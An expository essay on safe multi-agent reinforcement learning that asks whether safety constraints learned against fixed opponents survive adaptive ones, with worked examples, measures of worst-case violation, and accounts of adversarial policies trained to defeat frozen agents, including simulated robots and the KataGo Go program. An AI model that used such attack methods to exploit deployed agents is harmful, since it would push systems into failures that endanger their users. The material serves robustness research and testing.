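# Whether safe behaviour learned against fixed opponents survives opponents that adapt

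## What it means to be safe against a fixed opponent

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action or into a probability for each possible action. Safe reinforcement learning adds another number, the safety cost, which measures how much the agent breaks a safety rule, such as a ban on collisions or a cap on the dose of a drug. A constraint requires the expected safety cost to stay at or below a stated limit.

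Many agents act among others whose interests conflict with theirs, such as self-driving cars merging between human drivers, trading programs in a market full of other programs, and network defences facing intruders. Developers can train such an agent until it meets its safety constraint against a given set of opponents. It is much less clear whether the agent will still meet that constraint once an opponent learns from its behaviour and adapts. Most experiments on adaptive opponents measure whether the agent loses the game it is playing. This is slightly different from measuring safety, because an agent can break a safety rule and still win, or lose often without breaking any.

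### The constrained problem

For a single agent the usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a cost $c$. The next state then follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. For a policy $\pi$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later steps count for less, the expected reward and expected cost are

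$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the task is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi)\le d$. If the cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, $J_c$ is essentially the (discounted) probability of failure, so a limit of $d=0.05$ tolerates failure about one time in twenty. For some purposes that is too weak. A robot arm can wreck itself by exceeding its torque limit once, and for such cases Kushwaha and colleagues describe instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. Designers often enforce these with a safety filter, a component that overrides an unsafe action. The expected-cost form remains the most common.

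In a Markov game, several players choose actions at the same time, and their combined choice determines the next state and everyone's reward. A constrained Markov game adds cost functions and limits for the players. Definitions differ on whose actions directly affect a player's cost. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026), each player's cost depends on everyone's actions. In the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), it depends only on the state and that player's own action, so another player can raise it only by first changing the state.

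Under either definition, whether a policy is safe depends on what the other players do. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* treats feasibility as a property of all the players' policies together, and *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) defines its safe set over joint policies. Much of this literature concerns teams. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), for example, uses one shared cost and one budget per episode for the whole team. Team members all want the constraint to hold, but an opponent may not.

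*Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) contains a condition closer to the competitive case, under which, for any policies the others use, each player has a policy that satisfies its own constraints. That policy can depend on which policies the others chose. An agent that must commit before it knows its opponent needs a single policy that satisfies its constraints against every opponent it might face.

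### A fixed opponent is part of the environment

Take two players, the agent with policy $\pi$ and an opponent with policy $\mu$. Training against a fixed opponent $\mu_0$ means solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,\mu_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,\mu_0)\le d .$$

Because $\mu_0$ never changes, the agent can average over the opponent's actions $b$ and forget that there is an opponent at all:

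$$P_{\mu_0}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \mu_0(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),\qquad c_{\mu_0}(s,a)=\sum_b \mu_0(b\mid s)\,c(s,a,b).$$

The reward averages in the same way. This leaves an ordinary constrained problem for one agent, in which the other driver's habits are a fixed part of the environment, like the friction of the road. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, build this averaging into the agent's learning rule, using the agent's own beliefs about the opponent in place of $\mu_0$. Any resulting guarantee applies only to $J_c(\pi,\mu_0)$ and puts no bound on $J_c(\pi,\mu)$ for any other $\mu$.

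A fixed opponent can still respond to moves. Gallego and colleagues treat tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, as a stationary opponent because its rule never changes. The reduction then works only if the state records the last move. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, an agent with that memory learned to cooperate, while an agent without it drove the tit-for-tat player into defection.

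Fixed opponents can still be strong. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated robots that had trained in pairs against random old versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. But when training stops, those opponents are a finite set of policies. Success against them is evidence of how well the agent does against that set, and against new opponents only to the extent that they resemble it.

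### The junction

For example, an agent at a junction either enters or waits, while another driver either yields or rushes. Entering gives a reward of 1 if the driver yields and 0 if the driver rushes, and waiting always gives 0.2. Entering when the driver rushes has a safety cost of 1, every other outcome has a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.05. If the agent enters with probability $p$ and the driver independently rushes with probability $q$, the expected reward is $p(1-q)+0.2(1-p)$ and the expected cost is $pq$.

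| Driver | Agent always enters | Agent enters 25% of the time | Agent enters 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes 4% of the time | reward 0.96, cost 0.04 | reward 0.39, cost 0.01 | reward 0.238, cost 0.002 |
| Rushes 20% of the time | reward 0.80, cost 0.20 | reward 0.35, cost 0.05 | reward 0.23, cost 0.01 |
| Always rushes | reward 0, cost 1 | reward 0.15, cost 0.25 | reward 0.19, cost 0.05 |

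Against the driver who rushes 4% of the time, always entering is the best policy available, and it stays within the cost limit. Against the driver who always rushes, the same policy has a cost of 1, twenty times the limit. Even a driver who rushes 6% of the time is enough to break the constraint. The cost rises to 0.06 while the reward falls only from 0.96 to 0.94, so a developer who watched the reward would see almost no change. This is why exploitability, which measures how much an opponent can gain against a policy in the game itself, cannot replace a measure of violations.

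Entering 5% of the time is safe against every driver, because a collision requires the agent to enter. But the agent's reward against the mild driver falls from 0.96 to 0.238, barely more than the 0.2 it would get by never entering. Kushwaha and colleagues observe more generally that an agent among reckless others may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up too much reward.

Averages can hide the problem even when training included the bad opponent. Suppose the agent trains against 25 drivers, 24 who always yield and one who always rushes. If it meets them equally often and cannot tell them apart, each meeting has a 4% chance of a rush, and a policy of always entering passes the safety test even though the agent collides with the rushing driver every time they meet.

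The standard training method would not reveal any of this. It subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the safety cost from the reward, raising $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds the agent's limit and lowering it, but never below zero, while the cost is below the limit. With the 20% driver, $\lambda$ settles at 3. At that value, entering is worth $0.8-0.2\times 3=0.2$, the same as waiting, and the agent does best by entering at random a quarter of the time. With the 4% driver, the cost stays below the limit even if the agent always enters, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the agent learns the same policy as it would have with no safety rule.

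### Three ways of adapting

An opponent can train offline against a frozen agent. The reduction above works in both directions, because an agent with a fixed policy becomes part of the opponent's environment. The opponent then has a standard reinforcement learning task, as *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also points out. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker unlimited samples of the agent's actions but no view of its internal workings. They defend the frozen agent as realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also means that the agent does not change while the attacker trains against it. By the time the two meet, the adapted opponent is also a fixed policy, and a developer who had a copy of it could check the constraint against it in the usual way, but nobody has that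 copy at the time of the safety test.

Other opponents have no separate training phase and search for a weakness over repeated encounters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, includes a simple one. The agent picks one of two boxes, and a foe estimates its next choice from its past choices and puts the reward where the agent is least likely to look. An agent with a habit loses, and one that chooses at random does not. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, gives a general form. The opponent's policy in episode $t$ is

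$$g^t=R(\pi^{t-m+1},\dots,\pi^t),$$

where $R$ is a fixed reaction rule and $m$ is the number of recent episodes that the opponent takes into account, the current one included. Once the agent has kept to one policy for $m$ episodes, the response settles. A safety test that ends sooner records the behaviour of an opponent who has not finished reacting.

Such reactions also undermine the usual way of judging an agent in hindsight, which measures how much better another policy would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. Suppose a driver always rushes if the agent has entered on more than half of recent occasions, and otherwise rushes 4% of the time. An agent that always enters earns 0 at a cost of 1. Against the rushing it met, its best alternative was to wait and earn 0.2. But if it had entered half of the time, the driver would seldom have rushed, and the agent would have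 earned 0.58 at a cost of 0.02. Policy regret, the measure Arora uses, evaluates each alternative policy against the response that policy would have provoked.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proves that, without some bound on the opponent's memory, no learning algorithm for repeated choices of this kind can guarantee that average policy regret shrinks towards zero. Arora's positive results assume that the opponent's response varies smoothly with the agent's policy, which excludes the abrupt driver just described. They also concern lost reward and guarantee nothing about safety cost.

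Finally, the opponent may learn while the agent is still learning, so the environment each faces keeps changing. Gallego and colleagues had two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When each learned as if the other were a stable part of its environment, play did not converge. When one instead tracked how often the other had made each move and planned its replies accordingly, play converged to equilibrium. The tracking agent converged first, which gave the other a stable environment to learn in.

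While the agent and its opponent are both changing their policies, there is no single pair of policies at which to check the constraint, so violations have to be added up over the whole run. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, count only the amount by which each episode exceeds the limit. With a plain average, an agent that went over its limit in one episode and equally far under it in the next would satisfy the constraint.

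### Noise, strangers and adversaries

Gusts of wind, sensor noise and the fixed errors of a simulator disturb an agent but do not adapt to its policy. Ganguly and colleagues contrast such passive uncertainty with a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block and a hesitant one may invite others to accelerate. The theory of repeated decisions has long drawn this distinction, which *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) illustrates by contrasting the weather with competitors in a stock market.

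An agent can also violate its constraint against an unfamiliar opponent that does not adapt to it. If the agent from the junction moves to a town where drivers rush 10% of the time whatever it does, always entering has a cost of 0.10, which violates the constraint. *AI Safety Gridworlds* treats this as a separate problem, distributional shift, and tests it by moving a bridge over lava one cell from its training position. So a violation against a new opponent does not by itself show that adaptation caused it.

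Experiments can separate the effect of an unfamiliar opponent from the effect of one trained to beat a particular robot. Gleave and colleagues tested robots trained by self-play against two opponents unlike a normal player, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. In a penalty shootout, these opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. In a game where one robot must stop another from reaching a line, they won less than 1% of the time, while an opponent trained against the frozen robot won 86% and a normal opponent won 47%. Unfamiliarity alone therefore explains very little of the trained opponent's success in the blocking game, but possibly much of it in the shootout. These figures are win rates, and the robots were not under any safety limit.

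In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) propose a more direct criterion, which is whether the environment changes when the agent's strategy does. They compare four two-armed bandits, machines that hide a reward behind one of two arms. One player chooses an arm by coin flip 1,000 times, and another follows a fixed rule that pulls each arm exactly 500 times, so both use the arms about equally. The player who flips coins wins about half of the time on every machine. The formula that governs the machines implies that the predictable player should win 50% of the time on the indifferent machine, 28% and 13% on the two adversarial ones, and 72% on the friendly one.

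An opponent's adaptation need not hurt the agent. A driver at the junction who wants to get through and dislikes crashes will learn to yield to an agent that always enters, and the crash rate will fall to zero. The same driver will learn to rush past an agent that enters only 5% of the time, unless a crash is more than nineteen times as bad for the driver as getting through is good. Even though the driver means no harm, that agent's crash rate is then exactly at its limit of 0.05.

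## Worst-case loss and worst-case violation

Exploitability is the standard measure of an agent's worst-case loss. Developers need a similar measure of how far any opponent could push the agent past its safety limit.

### Exploitability

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The opponent's best response to a policy $\pi$ is the policy that leaves the agent with the lowest expected reward, and the value of the game, $v^*$, is the most that the agent can guarantee itself:

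$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi)=\arg\min_{\mu}J_r(\pi,\mu),\qquad v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}J_r(\pi,\mu).$$

The exploitability of $\pi$ is the amount by which its worst result falls short of that guarantee:

$$E(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\mu}J_r(\pi,\mu).$$

Exploitability is zero for an optimal policy and positive for any other. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this shortfall over the two players' seats. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses a version that also covers games that are not zero-sum. It adds up what each player could gain if it alone changed strategy. The sum is zero exactly when no player can gain this way, which means the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This version measures the exploitability of the whole set of strategies rather than of one agent's policy.

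Results against a particular opponent, even a very good one, can be a poor guide to exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 episodes on Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. The agent lost 0.72 points a game to a player close to optimal. A best response would have won about 2.39 points a game from it, slightly more than a best response would win from a player that acts at random.

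Exploitability measures how much an agent can lose, but not how hard it is to make the agent lose. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure weakness is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring this difficulty by how much training an opponent needs to beat the agent.

### Hold or back off

The matching quantity for safety uses cost in place of reward. If $M$ is the set of opponents that the developer allows for, a policy's highest expected safety cost and its worst-case violation are

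$$C(\pi)=\max_{\mu\in M}J_c(\pi,\mu),\qquad V(\pi)=C(\pi)-d .$$

A negative $V$ is a safety margin. At the junction, where the limit was 0.05, the worst-case violation is 0.95 for the agent that always enters and zero for the agent that enters 5% of the time.

A policy can have zero exploitability and still have a large worst-case violation. Suppose the agent can hold its position or back off, and the opponent can play A or B. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's.

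| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds | reward 0, cost 0 | reward 0.3, cost 1 |
| Agent backs off | reward −0.1, cost 0 | reward −0.1, cost 0 |

Holding guarantees the agent at least 0, and no policy guarantees more, so holding has zero exploitability. The opponent's best response is A, which causes no safety cost. But an opponent that gives up 0.3 in reward can play B and raise the safety cost from 0 to 1. An opponent trained to win learns to play B less because B lowers its reward. A developer who logged the safety cost early in the opponent's training would see some violations, but the fully trained opponent causes none.

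Backing off, by contrast, has an exploitability of 0.1 and no safety cost against any opponent. An agent that holds with probability $p$ has an exploitability of $0.1(1-p)$ and a worst-case cost of $p$, so making it safer also makes it more exploitable. The size of the exploitability doesn't indicate the size of the worst-case cost either. If backing off lost only 0.001, every policy in the game would have an exploitability of 0.001 or less, but the worst-case costs would still range from 0 to 1.

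Exploitability limits safety cost in games where breaking the rule always hurts the agent's score. Suppose that, whatever the opponent does, the agent's expected reward falls below the value of the game by at least $k$ times its expected safety cost. Then $C(\pi)\le E(\pi)/k$, and training an opponent to win is also a search for violations. A game where a robot is forbidden to fall over, and loses whenever it does, fits this description fairly well. The inequality fails in the hold-or-back-off game because the agent scores more when it breaks the rule.

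### Forced and avoidable cost

A high worst-case cost may be the agent's fault or may be beyond its control. Avoidable violation separates the two by comparing the policy with whichever policy has the lowest worst-case cost:

$$A(\pi)=C(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}C(\pi').$$

In the game above, backing off has zero cost, so all of the cost from holding is avoidable. Suppose instead that backing off had a cost of 0.6 against B. No mixture of the two actions would then have a worst-case cost below 0.6, so 0.6 of the cost from holding would be forced and 0.4 avoidable. With a limit of 0.05, the agent would break its constraint whatever it did. Retraining could remove at most 0.4 of the 0.95 violation, and the developer would have to change the task or the limit to remove the rest.

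This comparison suits an agent that must commit before it knows its opponent. Suppose two players each step left or right at once. If they choose the same side, they collide and the agent gets a penalty of 1. The agent's lowest worst-case expected penalty is 0.5, which it gets by tossing a coin, so by this measure a coin-tossing agent has no avoidable violation. But an agent that knew its opponent always steps left would step right and never collide. If the coin-tosser is instead compared with the best policy for each opponent separately, its avoidable violation against this opponent is 0.5.

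*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this second comparison, applied to reward. The attack looks for an opponent against which the victim does badly and some other agent does well. This comparison is probably the fairer one for an agent that can recognise its opponent during play.

Dynamic programming efficiently finds the policy with the lowest worst-case cost when there is a single safety cost and the opponent can choose its behaviour separately in every state. The problem is harder when the opponent is one of a fixed list and the agent does not know which. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with only two possible environments, which could equally be two opponents. Gradient descent, which improves a policy by small steps,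 can get stuck there at a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy achieves 0.1. A developer who trusted that result would wrongly report that a cost of 0.505 was unavoidable.

They also prove that finding a nearly best policy against a finite list is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. With several safety constraints, even deciding whether any policy satisfies them all in the worst case is NP-hard.

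### Which opponents to allow

All these quantities depend on the set $M$. If $M$ contains every physically possible opponent, it includes a driver who swerves into the agent at full speed. Every policy then has a worst-case cost near 1 and almost no avoidable violation, so the measure no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

This problem arises when researchers generate dangerous traffic to test self-driving cars. In *FREA*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) warn that without an upper bound on how adversarial the other cars are, a generator may produce collisions that nobody could avoid. They guide their generator by the tested car's "largest feasible region", the set of states from which it can still escape a collision. *ScenePilot* (2026) targets situations near the limit of what is physically solvable, where a solution exists but the tested car still fails.

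The boundary of the feasible region is an estimate. *SaFeR* (2026) notes that a region inferred from the behaviour of one fixed driving policy covers only part of the true region. Some situations that a better driver could escape will therefore appear infeasible, and a test that excludes them will understate avoidable violation.

Another way to narrow the set of opponents is by motive. Lauffer and colleagues study games in which both players share a reward, where an adversary rewarded for hurting its partner sabotages the game. In their example, the adversary picks an action that gives both players −1 whatever the partner does, so the partner learns nothing from it. They therefore allow only rational opponents, meaning that each one's policy is a best response to at least one policy the agent might have played.

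Under this rule, B only just qualifies in the hold-or-back-off game. It is a best response to an agent that backs off, because A and B then give the opponent the same 0.1. If the agent lost 0.09 instead of 0.1 by backing off against B, B would never be a best response, so the rule would exclude it and holding would count as perfectly safe. This seems to me the wrong rule for safety, since an intruder or a vandal may want to cause the violation and not care about the score.

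An alternative is to cap how much reward an opponent will give up. Against an agent that always holds, an opponent that plays B a fraction $q$ of the time loses $0.3q$ and causes a cost of $q$. If the limit on cost is 0.05, an opponent willing to lose 0.015 a game can bring the agent to that limit, and one willing to lose more can break the constraint. Reporting the cost at several caps shows how little reward an opponent must give up to cause a violation, which a single worst-case figure doesn't show.

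The worst case also depends on what the opponent can see. In the left-or-right game, an opponent that moves at the same time as the agent can force a cost of 0.5, but one that sees the agent's step first can match it every time and force a cost of 1. Some mathematical assumptions give the opponent this advantage implicitly. Under *sa*-rectangularity, the opponent chooses the worst outcome separately for each action the agent might take, as if it had already seen the action. The weaker *s*-rectangularity lets it choose separately in each state but not for each action, which fits simultaneous moves.

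Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The model changes what counts as a failure and leaves the other drivers unrestricted. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) explains that some drivers are always reckless, so the model guarantees only that a car following its rules will not be to blame for an accident. In that paper's version, a car is responsible if the situation was dangerous and the car broke the rules between the onset of danger and the crash. Reaction delays complicate this, because danger can begin at different times for the two cars. A safety cost that counts only crashes the car is to blame for can stay at zero against every opponent, but it does not limit how often the car crashes.

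### One weight and two worst cases

Once the developer has chosen a set of opponents, the natural aim is the best guaranteed reward among policies that are safe against all of them. Ganguly and colleagues pose this problem, which in terms of safety cost is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}J_r(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\mu}J_c(\pi,\mu)\le d .$$

The opponent that is worst for reward need not be the worst for the constraint. The usual training method puts a multiplier $\lambda$ on the safety cost and uses a single opponent that minimises the penalised reward. This opponent may not be the worst for either reward or the constraint.

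The hold-or-back-off game shows how this can fail if $\lambda$ starts too low. Against a holding agent, an opponent that switches from A to B loses 0.3 and gains $\lambda$ in penalties, so it plays B only if $\lambda$ is above 0.3. Suppose the cost limit is 0.05, $\lambda$ starts at zero, and both players respond optimally to its current value. The opponent plays A, the cost stays at 0, and the method never raises $\lambda$. The trained agent always holds and has met its constraint throughout training, but its worst-case violation is 0.95. If $\lambda$ instead starts above 0.3, the opponent plays B against a holding agent. $\lambda$ then settles at 0.4 and the agent holds 5% of the time, which is the correct solution.

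Giving each worst case its own opponent does not fully fix the weighted sum, because the weighted problem and the original one can still have different values. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this with a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The agent earns reward in one state and has to visit the other often enough to satisfy its constraint. The chance that an attempted move succeeds is uncertain, and a high chance is worst for the reward while a low chance is worst for the constraint.

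The gap between the weighted problem and the original may be small. Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they use a constraint threshold of 1, and no policy in their example can guarantee more than about 0.22. With an attainable threshold of 0.2, their formulas give 1.509 for the weighted problem and 1.5 for the original, a difference of less than 1%.

Gradient descent on the weighted sum can also stop at a policy that is not the best. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. Changes that help the objective in its worst environment hurt the constraint in a different one, and the two effects cancel. They proposed an algorithm with a guarantee of near-optimality, but have since withdrawn the guarantee in an erratum.

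*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a maximum. Its method reduces the larger of the scaled worst-case loss and the worst-case violation, each evaluated at its own worst case. The hardness results of Kitamura and colleagues (2026) cover maxima of this kind, so no efficient method can succeed on all such problems unless P = NP.

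### The rectified penalty and its tests

The algorithm in the 2026 paper by Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, RHC-UCRL, uses a rectified penalty, which charges the agent for exceeding the limit and gives no credit for staying below it:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\Big[J_r(\pi,\mu)-\lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi,\mu)-d\big]_+\Big],\qquad [x]_+=\max(x,0).$$

Fixing the weight $\lambda$ at a high value keeps it from falling to zero while the opponent is behaving well. The formula still has only one opponent, but if that opponent can cause a sizeable violation, doing so lowers the agent's score more than anything else it could do. In the hold-or-back-off game with $\lambda=30$, the agent ends up holding 5.05% of the time. The excess over 5% remains because the penalty for it is too small to make playing B worthwhile for the opponent. This excess shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

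RHC-UCRL applies this penalty while it is still learning how the environment works. It builds a range of plausible models from the data so far. It chooses the agent's policy by assuming the most favourable models in that range and the opponent that does the most harm under them. It then chooses an opponent for the episode by assuming the least favourable models. The agent and this opponent play the episode, and the new data narrow the range.

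Ganguly and colleagues prove that two running totals grow more slowly than the number of episodes $T$, provided the model is easy enough to learn, so that both averages shrink towards zero. One is regret, the shortfall in guaranteed reward compared with the best safe policy. The other is violation:

$$V_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_c(\pi_t,\mu_t)-d\big]_+ .$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the opponent that the algorithm chose for episode $t$. The regret total uses the worst opponent for each policy, but the violation total does not, so a small $V_T$ does not by itself guarantee that $V(\pi_t)$ is small. A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ reduces the remaining violation but loosens the regret bound.

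The proof assumes that the environment, the reward, the cost and both players' policies all change smoothly with the state. This excludes an opponent that switches abruptly from yielding to blocking as the agent approaches. The agent must know the reward and cost functions, and the true environment must lie within the range of plausible models with high probability. The bounds contain a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ is a constant greater than 1. Even with $C=1.1$, that factor is about $5\times10^{20}$ for an episode of 500 steps, so the bounds guarantee little for tasks of that length.

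The experiments cover two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart while an adversary disturbs the velocities of both. The safety cost is the cart's distance from the centre, and its total is limited to 30. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright and keeps it there, and each step it spends below a height of 0.7 adds 1 to the safety cost. The only baseline is RH-UCRL, an earlier algorithm that trains against an adversary but has no safety constraint.

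On CartPole, RHC-UCRL reached a reward close to 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below 30. RH-UCRL earned slightly less, and its cost stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000. On Pendulum, RH-UCRL earned more but remained unsafe throughout the evaluation, while RHC-UCRL stayed within its limit.

These tests are very small, and an algorithm with no safety constraint unsurprisingly violated one. A comparison with an agent trained with the constraint but without an adversary would have been more informative, because it would show how much of the safety came from preparing for an opponent. Ganguly and colleagues also did not freeze the trained agent and train a new opponent solely to raise its safety cost, so they did not measure its worst-case violation.

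## How an opponent learns to exploit a fixed policy

Researchers call an opponent an adversarial policy if it is trained to make one particular frozen agent fail, and they call that agent the victim. An adversarial policy can only make moves that any player could make, so it cannot tamper with the victim's sensors or code.

### Why a fixed policy might fail

The argument for expecting safe behaviour to fail against adaptive opponents has three premises. First, training shapes an agent's behaviour only in the situations its training opponents bring about. Second, an adaptive opponent can steer play into other situations. Third, it can find, with modest effort, situations in which the agent fails.

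The limits of training follow from the learning rule. Many methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases expected reward, which is

$$\nabla_\theta J_r(\pi_\theta,\mu_0)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ comes up against the training opponent $\mu_0$, with later steps counting for less, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ there. A state that never comes up has $d(s)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum. A penalty on safety cost enters the same sum, so training does not directly correct unsafe behaviour in states that never come up against $\mu_0$. The agent's behaviour there depends on how its neural network generalises from the states it did visit, and it may still be safe.

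An opponent can make an agent's rare mistakes frequent by steering games toward the positions where they occur. Suppose an agent always fails in a certain kind of position, which arises in one training game in a million. Over 50 million games it meets the position about 50 times, and those failures barely affect its average score. An opponent that can bring about the position in every game can make the agent fail in every game. The agent could avoid the position if it could predict the failure, but the lack of training that causes the failure may also prevent the agent from predicting it.

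Self-play trains an agent against a copy of itself that is trying to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, accept that this tends to remove easily discovered exploits. But the copy has the same gaps in its knowledge as the agent. If both wrongly believe that a group of stones is safe, neither will try to capture it, and their games will not reveal the mistake.

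Proofs also show that idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game leaves an opponent nothing to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns the best reply to its latest self cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If it instead replies to the average of all its past play, that average approaches one third for each move, which no opponent can beat. The proof requires an exact best response in every round, and only the average over the whole history becomes unexploitable, not the latest version.

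Deep reinforcement learning instead improves a neural network through small changes to its current parameters. Gleave and colleagues point out that self-play of this kind may never converge, or may settle where neither player can gain from a small change but could gain from a large one. An adversary that starts from random behaviour can find that large change.

Even a perfect equilibrium would protect only the agent's reward, as the hold-or-back-off game showed.

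### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots in four games: the penalty shootout and the blocking game described earlier, sumo wrestling between humanoids, and sumo between four-legged robots. Another team had trained the victims by self-play and released them. Each adversary trained against one frozen victim for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random starts and kept the best, a sensible way to estimate the worst case.

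The adversaries did not learn to play the games as intended. In the blocking game, the adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over although nothing had touched it. The shootout adversaries never stood up either.

In humanoid sumo, a player that falls first loses, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. Part of the adversaries' success may come from a rule change. The victims had less reason to learn to avoid falling before any contact, because such a fall counted as a draw in training and as a loss only in the test.

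Sumo is also the game in which losing is most like breaking a safety rule. If the robots had been forbidden to fall, the 88% loss rate would also have been a violation rate.

To find out how the blocking adversary won, the researchers hid it from the runner. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| Opponent | Runner sees opponent | Opponent hidden from runner |
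|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | blocker wins 47% | blocker wins 78% |
| Adversary | adversary wins 86% | adversary wins 1% |

The runner was therefore physically able to get past the adversary almost every time, and it failed because of what it saw. Hiding the opponent is still a weak defence. It lowers the runner's worst loss rate in the table only from 86% to 78%, and a new adversary trained against a runner that can't see its opponent might do better than the normal blocker.

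An unfamiliar opponent alone does little harm in the blocking game, as the earlier comparison with random and motionless opponents showed. The same is true in sumo, where those opponents also won less than 1% of the time. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside the victims' networks against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to it. Under that model, the adversary provoked the least likely activity, but the activity provoked by the random opponent was only slightly more likely. The random opponent therefore also put the victims into very unusual internal states, which makes it more surprising that they still won most games against it. The victims generalised well to most unfamiliar situations, and finding the exceptions required training an adversary.

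An opponent can steer the victim further when it controls more of the victim's input. The adversaries did poorly against the four-legged sumo robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, and much better against the humanoids, whose positions take 24. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because image classifiers are also easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. But the comparison covers only two kinds of body, and a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple for other reasons.

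### An adversary for a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang and colleagues chose a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that plays out promising lines. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo played like a weak professional without search, and that with more than about 128 visits it played better than any human.

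They let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. This is more access than Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries, but anyone who can run a copy of an open-source program has it.

The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-play program assumes its opponent will play as it would itself. These predictions are accurate when KataGo plays without search but underestimate its strength when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating KataGo's whole search at each step, which predicts its replies better but multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search.

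The adversary started out playing at random, and a random player loses practically every game to KataGo, so it could have learned almost nothing from wins and losses alone. It could still learn from games it lost because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board. A curriculum helped too, in which the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half of its games. Once it reached the strongest network, KataGo's search increased in stages up to 131,072 visits, and the adversary had to win three quarters of its games to advance. This curriculum relied on KataGo's developers having published networks from every stage of its training, which an attacker on a closed system would probably not have.

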